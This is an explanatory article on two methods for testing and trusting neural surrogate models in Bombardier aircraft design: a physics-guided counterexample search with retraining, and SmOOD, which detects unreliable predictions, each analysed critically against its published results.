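# Foutse Khomh and Houssem Ben Braiek on reliable neural surrogate models in aircraft design

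## Why aircraft designers use neural surrogates, and how this work began

A surrogate model is a fast, approximate model that engineers use in place of a slow simulation or a physics-based model. In aircraft design, it typically estimates one property of an aircraft, such as the length of runway it needs, from details such as its wing shape, engine thrust and component masses. Engineers have built surrogates with statistical methods for decades. More recently, many have turned to neural networks, which can model more complicated relationships but can also fail on unfamiliar inputs without any sign that they have failed.

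Foutse Khomh, a software engineering researcher at Polytechnique Montréal, and Houssem Ben Braiek, then his doctoral student, worked on this problem with engineers at the aircraft manufacturer Bombardier. They developed two methods. The first, a physics-guided method, searches for realistic inputs for which a network's predictions violate known physics, then retrains the network on them. The second, SmOOD (smoothness-based out-of-distribution detection), flags designs for which a network's predictions should not be trusted and sends them back to the simulator.

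### The cost of simulating every design

An early aircraft design can be described by a list of numbers. *SmOOD* (Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues, 2022) uses 15, which cover the proportions of the wing, the geometry of the fuselage, the engine thrust and the mass of various parts. Design optimization is the search for values that give the best aircraft while meeting every requirement. An optimization program generates a candidate, a simulator computes how that aircraft would perform, and the program uses the result to pick the next candidate, repeating this loop thousands of times.

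The simulator in this loop is the high-fidelity model, the slower, trusted physics-based simulation that a surrogate imitates. It solves coupled equations derived from conservation laws, step by step over a grid of points in space and time. This is far cheaper than physical testing, but Ben Braiek and colleagues estimate that simulating thousands of configurations typically takes several days. Their own simulator was faster, running the 1,960 configurations in their test set in just under three hours, or about 5.4 seconds each. Even at that speed, trying every combination of only three values for each of the 15 variables would take 14.3 million runs and about two and a half years. Real optimizers need far fewer runs, but engineers keep returning to the simulator because marketing analysts recommend new requirements and the design variables have to change with them.

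With a surrogate, engineers pay most of the simulation cost once. They run the high-fidelity model on a sample of configurations, fit a cheap model to the results, and let the optimizer query the cheap model. Bombardier's engineers chose their sample by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each variable into equal levels and combines the levels so that a modest number of points covers every range. This gave 2,259 configurations for training and the 1,960 for testing. For each one the simulator supplied three quantities:

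- maximum takeoff weight, the heaviest weight at which the pilot may attempt to take off;
- time to climb, the time the aircraft needs to reach a reference cruise altitude at constant airspeed;
- balanced field length, the shortest runway on which the aircraft can either take off or, if an engine fails, stop safely.

### Gaussian processes, neural networks and time to climb

The standard statistical surrogate is the Gaussian process. It starts from the assumption that similar designs perform similarly, and a function called the kernel makes "similar" precise. The kernel in the SmOOD study, the radial basis function, scores the similarity of two designs $x$ and $x'$, up to a constant factor, as

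$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The score is 1 for identical designs and falls towards zero as they move apart. The length $\ell$ controls how quickly it falls. To predict the performance of a new design, the Gaussian process combines the simulated results of known designs, with weights that depend on these scores. Engineers like that it also returns a standard deviation, an estimate of its uncertainty that grows with distance from the known designs. A drawback is that the same $\ell$ applies across the whole design space, which assumes that the output varies at roughly the same rate everywhere.

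A feedforward neural network passes its inputs through successive layers instead of using a kernel. A network with $L$ layers computes $f(x) = f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds adjustable constants and, except at the output, applies a simple nonlinear function. Here that function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average squared error between the network's outputs and the simulator's. The learned function can be steep in one region and nearly flat in another. But an ordinary feedforward network returns a single number for any input, with no estimate of uncertainty.

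This difference came to matter at Bombardier when engineers used a Gaussian process to predict time to climb. Its predictions were so poor that the optimizer could not converge on a feasible design, and they had to rerun the optimization with the high-fidelity model, which the surrogate was meant to avoid. Two senior Bombardier engineers interviewed for the SmOOD study said the work on reliable neural surrogates began with this failure. Time to climb is hard to predict with any model that assumes even smoothness, because the simulated aircraft range from ones that fail to take off to ones that climb rapidly, and two numerically similar designs can behave very differently.

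Ben Braiek and colleagues then compared the two kinds of surrogate on all three quantities. They measured error as NRMSE, the root mean square error divided by the range of the output. An NRMSE of 0.17 means a typical error of 17% of that range.

| Quantity | Gaussian process error | Neural network error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum takeoff weight | 0.0363 | 0.0319 | 12% |
| Time to climb | 0.1698 | 0.0803 | 53% |
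| Balanced field length | 0.0439 | 0.0361 | 18% |

They conclude that the networks outperform Gaussian processes on all three quantities. The evidence is strong for time to climb, where the 99% confidence intervals are far apart (0.163 to 0.176 for the Gaussian process and 0.067 to 0.094 for the network). For the other two quantities, the intervals mostly overlap, so the advantage could be small or absent. The comparison also somewhat favored the networks, which were tuned for hours over many possible settings, while the Gaussian process had only one kernel. A kernel better suited to abrupt changes might have closed part of the gap. A typical error of 8% of the range is also still large for aircraft design.

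The Gaussian processes took about 0.3 seconds to predict the whole test set and the neural networks at most 0.016 seconds, compared with three hours of simulation. Both are so much faster than the simulator that speed is no reason to prefer the network. Building the network is the slow part. Tuning the one for time to climb took almost 23 hours, and the simulator, at 5.4 seconds a run, needed more than six hours to produce its training and test data. In the combined time, the simulator could have assessed roughly 19,000 configurations directly. The network therefore saves time only if engineers reuse it, which the Bombardier engineers expected to do. They said that one surrogate can serve many optimization studies and that most changes to the simulations would require some further training rather than a new network.

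The wider field has also moved toward neural networks. *Introduction of Applied Aerodynamics Surrogate Modeling Benchmark Cases* is a January 2025 conference paper by Bekemeyer, Hariharan and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center, NASA and the US military. They describe Gaussian processes as one of several long-established techniques, and say attention has more recently turned to neural networks thanks to better hardware and software libraries. They also report that applied aerodynamics had no common public test cases for comparing surrogates, so they introduce four. One holds 52,480 simulations of airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. A simple feedforward network trained on twelve airfoil shapes predicted the performance of a shape outside its training data better than linear interpolation in almost all conditions.

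There is less evidence from aircraft makers themselves. Aerospace America, the magazine of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, describes how Otto Aviation uses AI surrogates from the software company Luminary Cloud in designing its Phantom business jet. The two companies and the chipmaker NVIDIA have released a model of wings at near-sonic speeds, built on more than 3,000 simulations. The article shows that a manufacturer is willing to use neural surrogates in its design loop. But much of the account comes from the vendor, and it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how often the surrogates mislead engineers.

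### Held-out tests and hybrid optimization

The errors in the table come from held-out tests, which measure a model on data kept out of training but collected in the same way. Such a test can reveal that a network has merely memorized its training examples, but it is much less likely to reveal flaws in the data as a whole. In his doctoral thesis, *Debugging and Testing Deep Learning Software Systems*, Ben Braiek (2022) points out that the test data are usually a portion of the same collection and so tend to inherit its biases. If the collection has few examples of some type of aircraft or flight condition, the test has few too, and a network can score well while being wrong about those cases.

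Optimization makes this worse because an optimizer searches for the best score, and a surrogate's error can produce a good score as easily as a good design can. A few errors that make designs look better than they are may therefore matter more than the average error suggests. The Bombardier engineers explained that an automated study ends in one best configuration, which goes to managers and other engineering teams. If a few percent of the predictions behind it were unreliable, they said, its inefficiency might go unnoticed for quite a while.

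Hybrid optimization can limit this risk while keeping most of the speed. The search uses the surrogate by default and the high-fidelity model for doubtful cases. SmOOD is a rule for deciding which cases are doubtful. Such a rule has to send enough designs to the simulator to catch the surrogate's errors, but not so many that the search becomes slow again.

### Networks that learn from flight tests

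Hybrid optimization needs a simulator to fall back on, but some of the networks that Khomh and Ben Braiek studied had none. In *Physics-Guided Adversarial Machine Learning for Aircraft Systems Simulation*, Ben Braiek, Reid and Khomh (2022) trained networks on measurements from test flights to replace a physics-based model that engineers would otherwise have to write by hand. Writing such a model takes comprehensive knowledge of the aircraft's physics, then demanding work to calibrate and validate it, whereas a network needs only the measurements.

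Measurements, however, are expensive. One of the two networks predicts the wing's angle of attack (its angle to the oncoming air) from airspeed, weight and the positions of the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that add lift at low speed. It had 1,338 data points, each a stretch of steady flight. The other network, which had 90 data points, predicts the temperature of the wing's leading edge while hot air keeps it free of ice. A pilot may have to hold steady conditions for tens of minutes, with the anti-icing system in a precise configuration, to produce one usable point.

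With so little data, a held-out test reveals little about rare or extreme conditions, and collecting more data requires more flights. A designer who doubts a SmOOD network's answer can compute the true one in a few seconds. Engineers can't do this for the anti-icing network, but they do know some physics, for instance that hotter air entering the wing should not make its skin colder. The physics-guided method turns such knowledge into tests.

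### The people and the DEEL project

Khomh and Ben Braiek came to aircraft research from software testing. Ben Braiek completed his thesis under Khomh's supervision in August 2022. It begins with two tools for finding bugs in the programs that train neural networks. It then presents DeepEvolution, which uses search algorithms modelled on evolution and animal swarms to find distorted images, sound recordings and text that a network misclassifies. The physics-guided method applies the same kind of search to flight conditions, and the final technical chapter covers SmOOD.

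Ben Braiek spent more than two years of his doctorate as a resident researcher at Bombardier. In his thesis, he credits Thomas Reid, a senior system engineer there, with introducing him to aircraft simulation and helping him interview the company's engineers. Reid is a co-author of both papers, though by SmOOD he was affiliated with Sycodal, another Montreal company. SmOOD's other co-authors are Ali Tfaily and Ciro Guida, both with Bombardier e-mail addresses. Working with Bombardier gave the researchers real design problems and flight data. It also means the expert opinions in both papers come from engineers at the company that supplied the problems and helped fund the work.

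The funding came through DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a research programme run jointly in Quebec and France. DEEL aims to develop machine learning that can pass certification, the formal demonstration of safety that aviation requires. Université Laval (2020) announced a Quebec budget of C$7.5 million for 20 research teams from five universities, working with Bombardier, the helicopter maker Bell Textron Canada, the flight-simulator company CAE and Thales Canada.

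The Quebec part probably began in 2020, the year the partners themselves give. Their joint press release, IRT Saint Exupéry's *AI and critical systems in aerospace, transport and mobility* (2022), dates the work in Quebec to 2020 and the work in France to 2018, and Université Laval reported that the Quebec launch took place on 14 September 2020. The French trade publication ActuIA gives 15 May 2019, which may refer to an earlier administrative step, but it does not explain the date. The first phase in Quebec ran until December 2025 and produced more than 67 scientific publications and 24 doctorates, according to IID's *DEEL*, a review by Université Laval's Institute Intelligence and Data.

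The manuscript of the physics-guided aircraft paper is dated 25 August 2021, earlier than SmOOD's, but *IEEE Transactions on Reliability* did not publish it until 2023. SmOOD, the other aircraft paper, appeared in 2022 at ASE, a leading conference on automated software engineering.

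## Testing a network against physical rules and retraining it

The physics-guided method finds and corrects violations of known physics without new flights. Khomh and Ben Braiek tried it on both flight-test networks, one for angle of attack and one for wing anti-icing.

### Writing the rules with engineers

In a sensitivity rule, an engineer states how an output must change, or that it must stay the same, when given inputs change. Ben Braiek and colleagues derive the rules for angle of attack from basic physics. In steady flight, lift roughly equals weight, and a wing produces lift by deflecting air downward. A faster aircraft needs less deflection to carry the same weight, so it flies at a smaller angle, while a heavier one needs more deflection and a larger angle. Slats and flaps add lift, so extending them reduces the angle. One rule therefore requires the predicted angle to fall when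 airspeed rises, weight falls, or the slats and flaps extend. A second rule requires the angle to rise when those inputs move the other way.

The anti-icing network has eight inputs and two outputs, the temperatures at two sensors on the wing's leading edge. While the system is on, the skin should get warmer if the hot air entering the wing is hotter or at higher pressure, or if the outside air is warmer. It should also get warmer at higher altitude, where thin air carries away less heat, and at a lower airspeed or angle of attack. While the system is off, no hot air flows, so the rules leave out its temperature, along with airspeed and altitude. Slats and flaps are left out of all the rules because their effect depends on exactly where a sensor sits, and working it out would take a detailed airflow simulation.

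Each network also has a rule that its output must stay nearly constant when its inputs barely change, as with small fluctuations in a sensor reading. This rule checks smoothness rather than a law of physics.

Every rule has a tolerance, the deviation that engineers accept because measurements are noisy. Early versions of the method had no tolerances, so they reported many violations in which the output had moved only slightly in the wrong direction. Retraining then made the network follow theory too rigidly on noisy data.

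### Searching around each real flight

The search starts from a real flight point $x$ and looks for a changed version, $\hat{x}$, that breaks a rule. The rule sets the boundaries. If it concerns a rise in input 1 and a fall in input 2, the program searches the region

$$x_1 < \hat{x}_1 < M_1, \qquad m_2 < \hat{x}_2 < x_2$$

where $M_1$ is the highest value engineers expect for input 1 and $m_2$ the lowest for input 2. Inputs that the rule doesn't mention may vary only within their own tolerance. (The printed formula for those inputs has its minimum and maximum the wrong way round, which would let them vary over their full range.)

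Many points in such a region describe impossible flight conditions. The program discards them using flight envelopes from Bombardier's internal specifications, which define the airspeeds and outside temperatures possible at each altitude. It also discards points that exceed the airspeed limit for flying with slats or flaps out.

Ben Braiek and colleagues base this filter on the US certification rule for large aircraft, which they quote as requiring equipment to work under "all foreseeable operating conditions". The older text, in the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Sec. 25.1309 Equipment systems and installations* (2022), reads "under any foreseeable operating condition". The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in force since September 2024, drops the word "foreseeable" and requires equipment to perform as intended "under the airplane operating and environmental conditions".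 Both versions apply to equipment installed on an aircraft, not to the models its designers use. The researchers use the rule to decide which test inputs are worth trying, and the change in wording doesn't affect that use.

The program scores each remaining candidate by how far the network's prediction $f$ moves in the wrong direction:

$$\text{dev}(x,\hat{x}) = \begin{cases} f(x)-f(\hat{x}) & \text{if the output should rise} \\ |f(x)-f(\hat{x})| & \text{if it should stay constant} \\ f(\hat{x})-f(x) & \text{if it should fall} \end{cases}$$

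A candidate is a counterexample if its deviation exceeds the tolerance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that airspeed rises, so the angle of attack should fall, but the predicted angle rises from 5.0° to 5.6°. The deviation is 0.6°, so with a tolerance of 0.2° this candidate is a counterexample.

The score measures only movement in the wrong direction. A network that gave the same angle for every flight would have zero deviation and pass every test. A network whose predictions were all ten degrees too high would also pass, as long as they rose and fell correctly. Passing the tests therefore can't replace accuracy on measured data.

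Ben Braiek and colleagues compared three ways of generating candidates:

- Particle swarm optimization moves a group of candidates around the region. Each candidate moves toward the best input it has found so far and the best that the whole group has found, while keeping some of its previous momentum.
- A genetic algorithm selects high-scoring candidates as parents, combines the values of each pair and randomly alters some of the offspring.
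- Random sampling draws candidates without using the scores, and serves as the baseline.

All three need only the network's predictions, so they work on any type of model. This program stores every counterexample it finds, along with the original flight, the expected direction of change and the tolerance, because retraining needs all of them. An ordinary optimizer would return only the worst input.

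### Retraining with a penalty

Nobody has flown the counterexamples, so their true outputs are unknown. Engineers know only which way the output should have moved from the real flight. The retraining step turns that into a penalty. With $t$ for the tolerance, it is

$$R(x,\hat{x}) = \begin{cases} \left(\max(t,\ f(x)-f(\hat{x}))-t\right)^2 & \text{if the output should rise} \\ \max\left(t^2,\ (f(x)-f(\hat{x}))^2\right)-t^2 & \text{if it should stay constant} \\ \left(\max(t,\ f(\hat{x})-f(x))-t\right)^2 & \text{if it should fall} \end{cases}$$

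The penalty is zero for deviations within the tolerance and grows progressively for larger ones. In the example above, it is $(0.6-0.2)^2 = 0.16$. If the rule instead required the output to stay constant, the penalty for the same deviation would be $0.36-0.04 = 0.32$, twice as much.

Retraining starts from the finished network and works through the real flights in small batches. For each batch it minimizes

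$$\text{data loss} + \lambda R$$

where the data loss is the average squared error on the measured flights and $R$ is the average penalty on the counterexamples derived from them. (The pseudocode in the paper adds the data loss twice and omits the penalty. The formula is clearly what the researchers intended.)

The weight $\lambda$ has to change during training. At the start, the network fits its data well and breaks many rules, so the penalty is far larger than the data loss. With a weight of 1, training would chase the penalty and let accuracy collapse. Batches also differ, since some flights have many counterexamples and others none. The program therefore recalculates the weight for each batch as

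$$\lambda = 10^{\lfloor \log_{10}(L_0/R) \rfloor}$$

where $L_0$ is the network's average data loss before retraining and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. If $L_0$ is 0.05 and the penalty is 2, the ratio is 0.025, the weight is 0.01 and the weighted penalty is 0.02. If training then cuts the penalty to 0.02, the weight rises to 1 and the weighted penalty is 0.02 again.

The weighted penalty always lies between a tenth of $L_0$ and $L_0$. This keeps it from overwhelming the data at the start, but the pressure to fix violations hardly falls as they shrink, and a batch with one slight violation can weigh as much as a batch with hundreds of serious ones.

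### What the searches found

Both networks made predictions that broke the physical rules. The table gives the number of distinct counterexamples that each method found around the training flights after generating about 903,000 inputs, averaged over ten splits of the data. It also gives the share of all counterexamples that were exact duplicates.

| Search method | Angle of attack: counterexamples | Angle of attack: duplicates | Anti-icing: counterexamples | Anti-icing: duplicates |
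|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarm | 25,134 | 32% | 3,885 | 82% |
| Random sampling | 3,186 | 0% | 67 | 0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 2,161 | 10% | 56 | 35% |

The swarm found about eight times as many counterexamples as random sampling for angle of attack and 58 times as many for anti-icing. It also stayed inside the flight envelope more often. The genetic algorithm did worse than random sampling on both networks, which surprised the researchers. Its poor performance may be specific to these problems. When Ben Braiek tested DeepEvolution on six classifiers, the swarm found more failures than random sampling on all six, and the genetic algorithm found more on four.

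The swarm's counts can't show how prevalent violations are, although Ben Braiek and colleagues suggest that their searches give insight into this. Once a swarm finds a violation, its candidates gather there, and the high duplicate rates are a sign of this. Removing duplicates helps only a little, because the program removes only exact duplicates. Two flights that differ by a thousandth of a knot count as two counterexamples, so thousands of counterexamples may represent one small flaw.

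Random sampling gives a better estimate of how often each network breaks a rule. For angle of attack, about 31% of the random inputs, or 284,000, fell inside the flight envelope, and 1.1% of those broke a rule. For anti-icing, 90% were valid and about one in 12,000 broke a rule. The same calculation with the swarm's results would give 6% for angle of attack and one in 230 for anti-icing. Even the random figures are shares of the search regions, not of actual flights. They also depend on the tolerances, which the researchers don't publish, so they can't show that the anti-icing network is sounder.

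The angle-of-attack network rarely broke the constancy rule, and its other violations were split almost evenly between the two directions. The anti-icing network often broke the constancy rule, meaning that input changes no larger than sensor noise moved the predicted temperature by more than the tolerance. Ben Braiek and colleagues attribute this partly to the shortage of data. Based on the layer sizes they report, that network has more than 43,000 parameters, fitted to 90 flight points.

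The engineers had already tried to compensate by building some physics into the training data. Half the time, the program altered data from a real flight so that the correct answer was known. For example, it set the hot-air pressure to zero, which makes the skin temperature equal the outside air temperature. The network's predictions still broke the rules, and they broke those for falling temperatures more often than those for rising temperatures, probably because most of the training flights had warm skin. This weakness is worrying in an anti-icing model because ice forms when the skin is cold.

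The Bombardier engineers recognized the search as an automated version of a check they already do. They ask what would happen if, say, one input to a model rose by 1%. The program tries thousands of such changes and reports the surprising results. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a network obeys the rules. Proving that would take formal verification.

### Repair and its effect on accuracy

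The researchers retrained each network separately on the counterexamples that each search method had derived from the training flights. They then checked whether the retrained networks still broke the physical rules on the counterexamples already found around the validation flights. They also measured each network's root mean square error on the validation flights.

| Network and search method | Counterexamples before → after | Removed | Error before → after |
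|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack, swarm | 39,551 → 5,747 | 85% | 0.498° → 0.996° |
| Angle of attack, random | 5,267 → 1,012 | 81% | 0.498° → 0.497° |
| Angle of attack, genetic | 2,850 → 636 | 78% | 0.498° → 0.444° |
| Anti-icing, swarm | 20,545 → 18 | 99.9% | 4.09 → 4.42°C; 7.52 → 6.83°C |
| Anti-icing, random | 509 → 0 | 100% | 4.09 → 4.73°C; 7.52 → 7.92°C |
| Anti-icing, genetic | 459 → 4 | 99.1% | 4.09 → 3.98°C; 7.52 → 7.16°C |

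The anti-icing rows give the errors for the two sensors in turn. The starting counts are higher than those from the search experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Retraining taught the networks something general, because it removed violations they had never trained on. But the researchers didn't repeat the search on the retrained networks. Retraining changes a network's predictions everywhere, so it can create new violations that a list made for the old network would miss. The removal rates of 78% to 100% therefore cover only the known violations, and the total number may have fallen by less.

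The rates are also a poor way to compare search methods. Ben Braiek and colleagues note that the swarm, which supplied the most counterexamples, achieved the highest average removal rate, and they conclude that more counterexamples lead to better repairs. However, each retrained network was tested only on counterexamples from its own search method, and a swarm's tightly clustered examples may be easier to fix together. The researchers similarly suggest that the anti-icing results were near-perfect because 90 flights produced counterexamples with little variety.

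Retraining on the swarm's counterexamples doubled the angle-of-attack error, while retraining on the genetic algorithm's reduced it by 11%. Ben Braiek and colleagues attribute the doubling to the sheer number of counterexamples. The penalty's design could explain how they increased the error. The penalty compares two predictions, so training can reduce it by changing either one, including the prediction for the real flight. Training can also reduce it by flattening the network's response, since a flat response breaks no rule. The data loss discourages both changes, but its relative influence shrinks as the penalty's weight rises.

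Random sampling found about as many counterexamples as the genetic algorithm, but retraining on them left the angle-of-attack error unchanged and made both anti-icing errors worse, so the number of counterexamples alone can't explain the genetic algorithm's advantage. The researchers say the genetic algorithm's examples were of better quality, but their only evidence for this is the lower error after retraining. Those examples reduced the two anti-icing errors by only 3% and 5%. These reductions could be due to chance, since the paper gives no confidence intervals and each of the ten validation sets contained only about nine flights.

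### Choosing between consistency and accuracy

The Bombardier engineers were willing to accept the doubled error. They argued that, in some applications, a network with an average error of 1° that follows the physics throughout the flight envelope can be more useful than one with an average error of 0.5° that often breaks the rules. The 0.5° average covers only conditions that pilots have flown, while engineers need the model for conditions that they haven't. A network that wrongly predicts that extra weight lowers the angle of attack would mislead them even if its average error were small.

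This argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't establish that accepting an extra half degree of error made the network more consistent with the rules. Retraining with the genetic algorithm also removed most of the known violations, and that network's error was only 0.444°. A new swarm search of the same size on all the retrained networks would show whether the less accurate one follows the rules better. Without that comparison, the case for accepting a 1° error rests on the judgment of the company's engineers, two of whom the researchers interviewed.

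The engineers also asked for control over the trade-off, so the researchers multiplied the automatic weight by a number, $\beta$, that users can set. The default is 1, and Ben Braiek's thesis specifies $\beta \geq 1$. Users can therefore give the rules more priority than the default but not less, even though the error doubled at the default setting. Allowing values below 1 would be a simple change. The researchers report results only for the default. In the thesis, Ben Braiek also proposes linking testing and retraining more closely by having the search look for the counterexamples that would most improve the network when it is retrained.

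The rules hold only under certain conditions. The one linking angle of attack to weight works for thin, smooth wings at small angles but fails near a stall, where a larger angle no longer gives more lift. Retraining on a rule where it doesn't hold would teach the network an error. Ben Braiek and colleagues describe the rules as local, but the search can move an input to the end of its expected range. The engineers warned that in more complicated systems, large or combined changes can have effects that simple rules miss, so the search would need tighter boundaries. Setting those boundaries takes the same expert knowledge as writing the rules.

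The swarm search is the best choice for finding faults before a network goes into use, while random sampling is better for estimating how much of the search region the faults occupy. The genetic algorithm is the safest starting point for retraining when accuracy matters, though the evidence for it comes mainly from the angle-of-attack network. A new swarm search should follow retraining, whichever method supplied the examples. With data from only 90 flights, a network's predicted temperatures would remain in doubt even if that search found no faults. After every version of retraining, the typical error at the second anti-icing sensor was still almost 7°C or more.

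## Deciding when to send a design back to the simulator

The physics-guided method repairs a network before engineers use it. SmOOD leaves the network unchanged and determines, for each design, whether to use the network's prediction or run the simulator.

### How SmOOD judges a prediction

SmOOD has to learn from examples of bad predictions. Ben Braiek and colleagues train the network, then compare its predictions with the simulator's results on held-out validation designs. From these they estimate the network's average error, with a 99% confidence interval, and use the top of the interval as a threshold. They label a design out-of-distribution (OOD) if its error exceeds the threshold. For time to climb, the interval runs from 6.6% to 8.7% of the output's range, so a design counts as OOD if its prediction is off by more than 8.7%.

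In use, SmOOD checks for a lack of smoothness in the network's predictions, a warning sign it can compute without the simulator. The simulator models mostly smooth physics, so its outputs tend to change gradually. For example, a slightly longer wing should change the takeoff weight only slightly. The network learns only from scattered designs, and its predictions can change sharply between them. If tiny changes to a design cause large changes in the prediction, the network has probably fitted that region badly.

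To measure this, SmOOD makes many small random changes $\Delta x$ to a design $x$, each between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, and computes four numbers that form the design's sensitivity profile:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{SA}(x) &= \mathbb{E}\,|f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)| \\
\text{SV}(x) &= \text{Var}\,|f(x+\Delta x)-f(x)| \\
\text{JA}(x) &= \lVert \mathbb{E}\,[J(x+\Delta x)] \rVert_F \\
\text{JV}(x) &= \lVert \text{Var}\,[J(x+\Delta x)] \rVert_F
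\end{aligned}$$

SA is the average change in the prediction and SV is the variance of that change. $J$ is the Jacobian, the list of the network's slopes. It has one slope for each of the 15 design variables, giving the rate at which the prediction changes when only that variable changes. JA uses the average of each slope over the nearby designs, and JV uses its variance. The Frobenius norm, written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, turns the 15 results into one number by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. (The printed formula for JV subtracts the average Jacobian from the design itself instead of from the Jacobian at that design. This is a misprint, which the thesis repeats.)

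The slope at a single point would be a poor guide, because this type of network is made of flat pieces joined at creases, where the slope jumps. As an invented example, suppose a network has one input and its slope is 2 everywhere around design A. At design B the prediction has a sharp peak, with a slope of 10 on one side and −10 on the other. The average slope at B is zero, so JA alone would suggest that the prediction varies less around B than around A. But JV is 100 at B and zero at A, and the average change in the prediction is five times as large at B.

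The researchers don't report the value of $\delta$, although the results could depend on it. A very small value would rarely extend beyond one flat piece, while a large one would capture real physical differences between designs.

The last component is a classifier that learns to tell OOD profiles from the rest. Bad predictions are rare, making up 5% of the validation designs for time to climb and about 1.5% for each of the other quantities. That is roughly 113, 36 and 32 examples if the researchers pooled all 2,259 training designs. A classifier could score well on such data by labeling every design safe. Ben Braiek and colleagues therefore use SVMSMOTE to generate synthetic OOD profiles from the real ones, mainly near the border between the two groups. They then train a gradient-boosting classifier, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before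 it. They chose this combination after trying four classifiers and four ways of generating examples.

The classifier gives each new design a risk score from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.5, the search uses the network's prediction. Otherwise, the design goes to the simulator. The researchers kept the default cutoff of 0.5 because they feared that tuning it would overfit the validation data.

### Errors caught and time saved

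Ben Braiek and colleagues tested SmOOD on the same three quantities and 1,960 test designs they had used to compare networks with Gaussian processes. Recall is the share of bad predictions that SmOOD flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. The numbers of designs below are calculated from the published percentages and running times.

| Quantity | Bad predictions | Recall | Precision | Simulator runs | Error before → after | Speed-up |
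|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum takeoff weight | 23 (1.17%) | 91% | 72% | 29 | 0.0319 → 0.0169 (−47%) | 68× |
| Time to climb | 103 (5.26%) | 93% | 70% | 138 | 0.0803 → 0.0441 (−45%) | 14× |
| Balanced field length | 22 (1.12%) | 73% | 76% | 21 | 0.0361 → 0.0317 (−12%) | 94× |

For time to climb, the network's error was already less than half of the Gaussian process's 0.1698, and SmOOD nearly halved it again.

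The speed-ups can be checked against the other columns. For takeoff weight, the network made bad predictions for 1.17% of designs. SmOOD forwarded 91% of these to the simulator, and they made up 72% of everything it forwarded. It therefore forwarded $1.17 \times 0.91 / 0.72 \approx 1.5\%$ of all designs. The network's running time is negligible, so the search should run about 68 times as fast as with the simulator alone, which matches the published figure.

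The paper and the thesis both give a speed-up of 14.2 for field length, the same as for time to climb. This must be an error, because the simulator alone took 2 hours 57 minutes 58 seconds and the hybrid took 1 minute 54 seconds, a ratio of about 94. The researchers also report an average speed-up of 58.36 over the three quantities, which fits a value of about 93 for field length, whereas 14.2 would make the average only 32.

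That average overstates the gain for a study that needs all three quantities. One simulator run supplies all of them, but the run is needed if any of the three predictions looks doubtful. SmOOD would send between 138 and 188 of the 1,960 designs to the simulator, depending on how much the flagged groups overlap. The search would be 10 to 14 times faster, which still cuts three hours to less than 20 minutes.

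Recall for takeoff weight and field length was estimated from very few designs. Treating the test designs as independent gives 95% confidence intervals of about 73% to 98% for takeoff weight and 52% to 87% for field length. The interval for time to climb, which had 103 bad predictions, is narrower, at 87% to 97%.

The field-length result also shows that recall can be a poor guide to how much the error falls. SmOOD caught 16 of the 22 bad predictions but reduced the error by only 12%. The network's error on that test set has a 99% confidence interval of 1.2% to 6.0% of the range. An interval that wide, with 1,960 designs, suggests that a few very large errors make up most of the total, and SmOOD probably missed at least one of them.

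### Large errors and unfamiliar designs

SmOOD labels a design out-of-distribution (OOD) when the network makes a large error on it, although the term usually means that a design is unlike the training data. The training and test designs appear to come from the same sampling plan, so most test designs should resemble the training data. Yet 41% of the test designs counted as OOD when the researchers applied their labeling rule to the Gaussian process for time to climb. Ben Braiek and colleagues describe the network's OOD designs as corner cases "rather than representing a novel distribution".

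The label does suit their stated aim of model-dependent detection, which means judging whether this particular network can be trusted on a given design. Whether a design needs a simulator run then depends on how well the network predicts it, not on how unusual it is. But the results only show that SmOOD finds bad predictions among designs much like those in the training data. They don't show whether it would work on truly new designs.

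One reason for doubt is that the network has a finite number of flat pieces, so its output becomes a straight line far enough from the training data. There, its slopes stop varying and JV falls to zero, so the profile could look stable just where the network is extrapolating. SmOOD has difficulty detecting any error that changes gradually from design to design, for the same reason that a constant error passes a sensitivity rule.

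The opposite mistake is to flag a steep prediction that is correct, since time to climb can change abruptly between similar designs. SmOOD partly avoids this because its classifier learns from actual errors and has no fixed limit on steepness. Its precision on time to climb is 70%, about the same as on takeoff weight, which suggests that the approach works reasonably well.

The meaning of OOD also affects how to interpret the researchers' comparison with Gaussian processes. They compared the Gaussian process's standard deviations for designs with large and small errors. The two groups overlapped almost completely, and the median was slightly lower for the large errors. For the network, all four parts of the sensitivity profile differed clearly between the groups. The researchers conclude that Gaussian processes are overconfident on OOD designs. The Bombardier engineers had seen the same problem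 when they used the uncertainty estimates to steer an optimizer.

This overconfidence is a weakness, but it concerns errors on familiar designs. Once engineers have fixed the kernel, a Gaussian process's standard deviation depends on where the known designs lie, not on their simulated results. So test designs scattered through the same space will get similar standard deviations, however wrong the predictions are.

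Gaussian processes can be very good at detecting data that really are unfamiliar. In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on fluid flowing past a cylinder, then tested it on flow from a more distant region, a different kind of flow, and random noise. A Gaussian process working on the network's internal representation ranked unfamiliar samples above familiar ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 to 1.000 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers tuned the kernel to separate the groups. They also warn that a Gaussian process may flag data that the surrogate handles well, which would waste simulator runs in hybrid optimization.

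Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA draw the same distinction for industrial surrogates in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026). They compared a Gaussian process, an ensemble (several networks whose disagreement indicates uncertainty) and dropout, which gets a similar disagreement from one network by randomly switching off parts of it. Their data covered car aerodynamics, airfoils and car crashes. The methods ranked differently depending on the dataset and the purpose, such as finding large errors or responding to unfamiliar shapes. The researchers recommend testing any warning score on both familiar and deliberately shifted cases before relying on it. SmOOD has passed such a test only on familiar cases.

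### The missing comparisons

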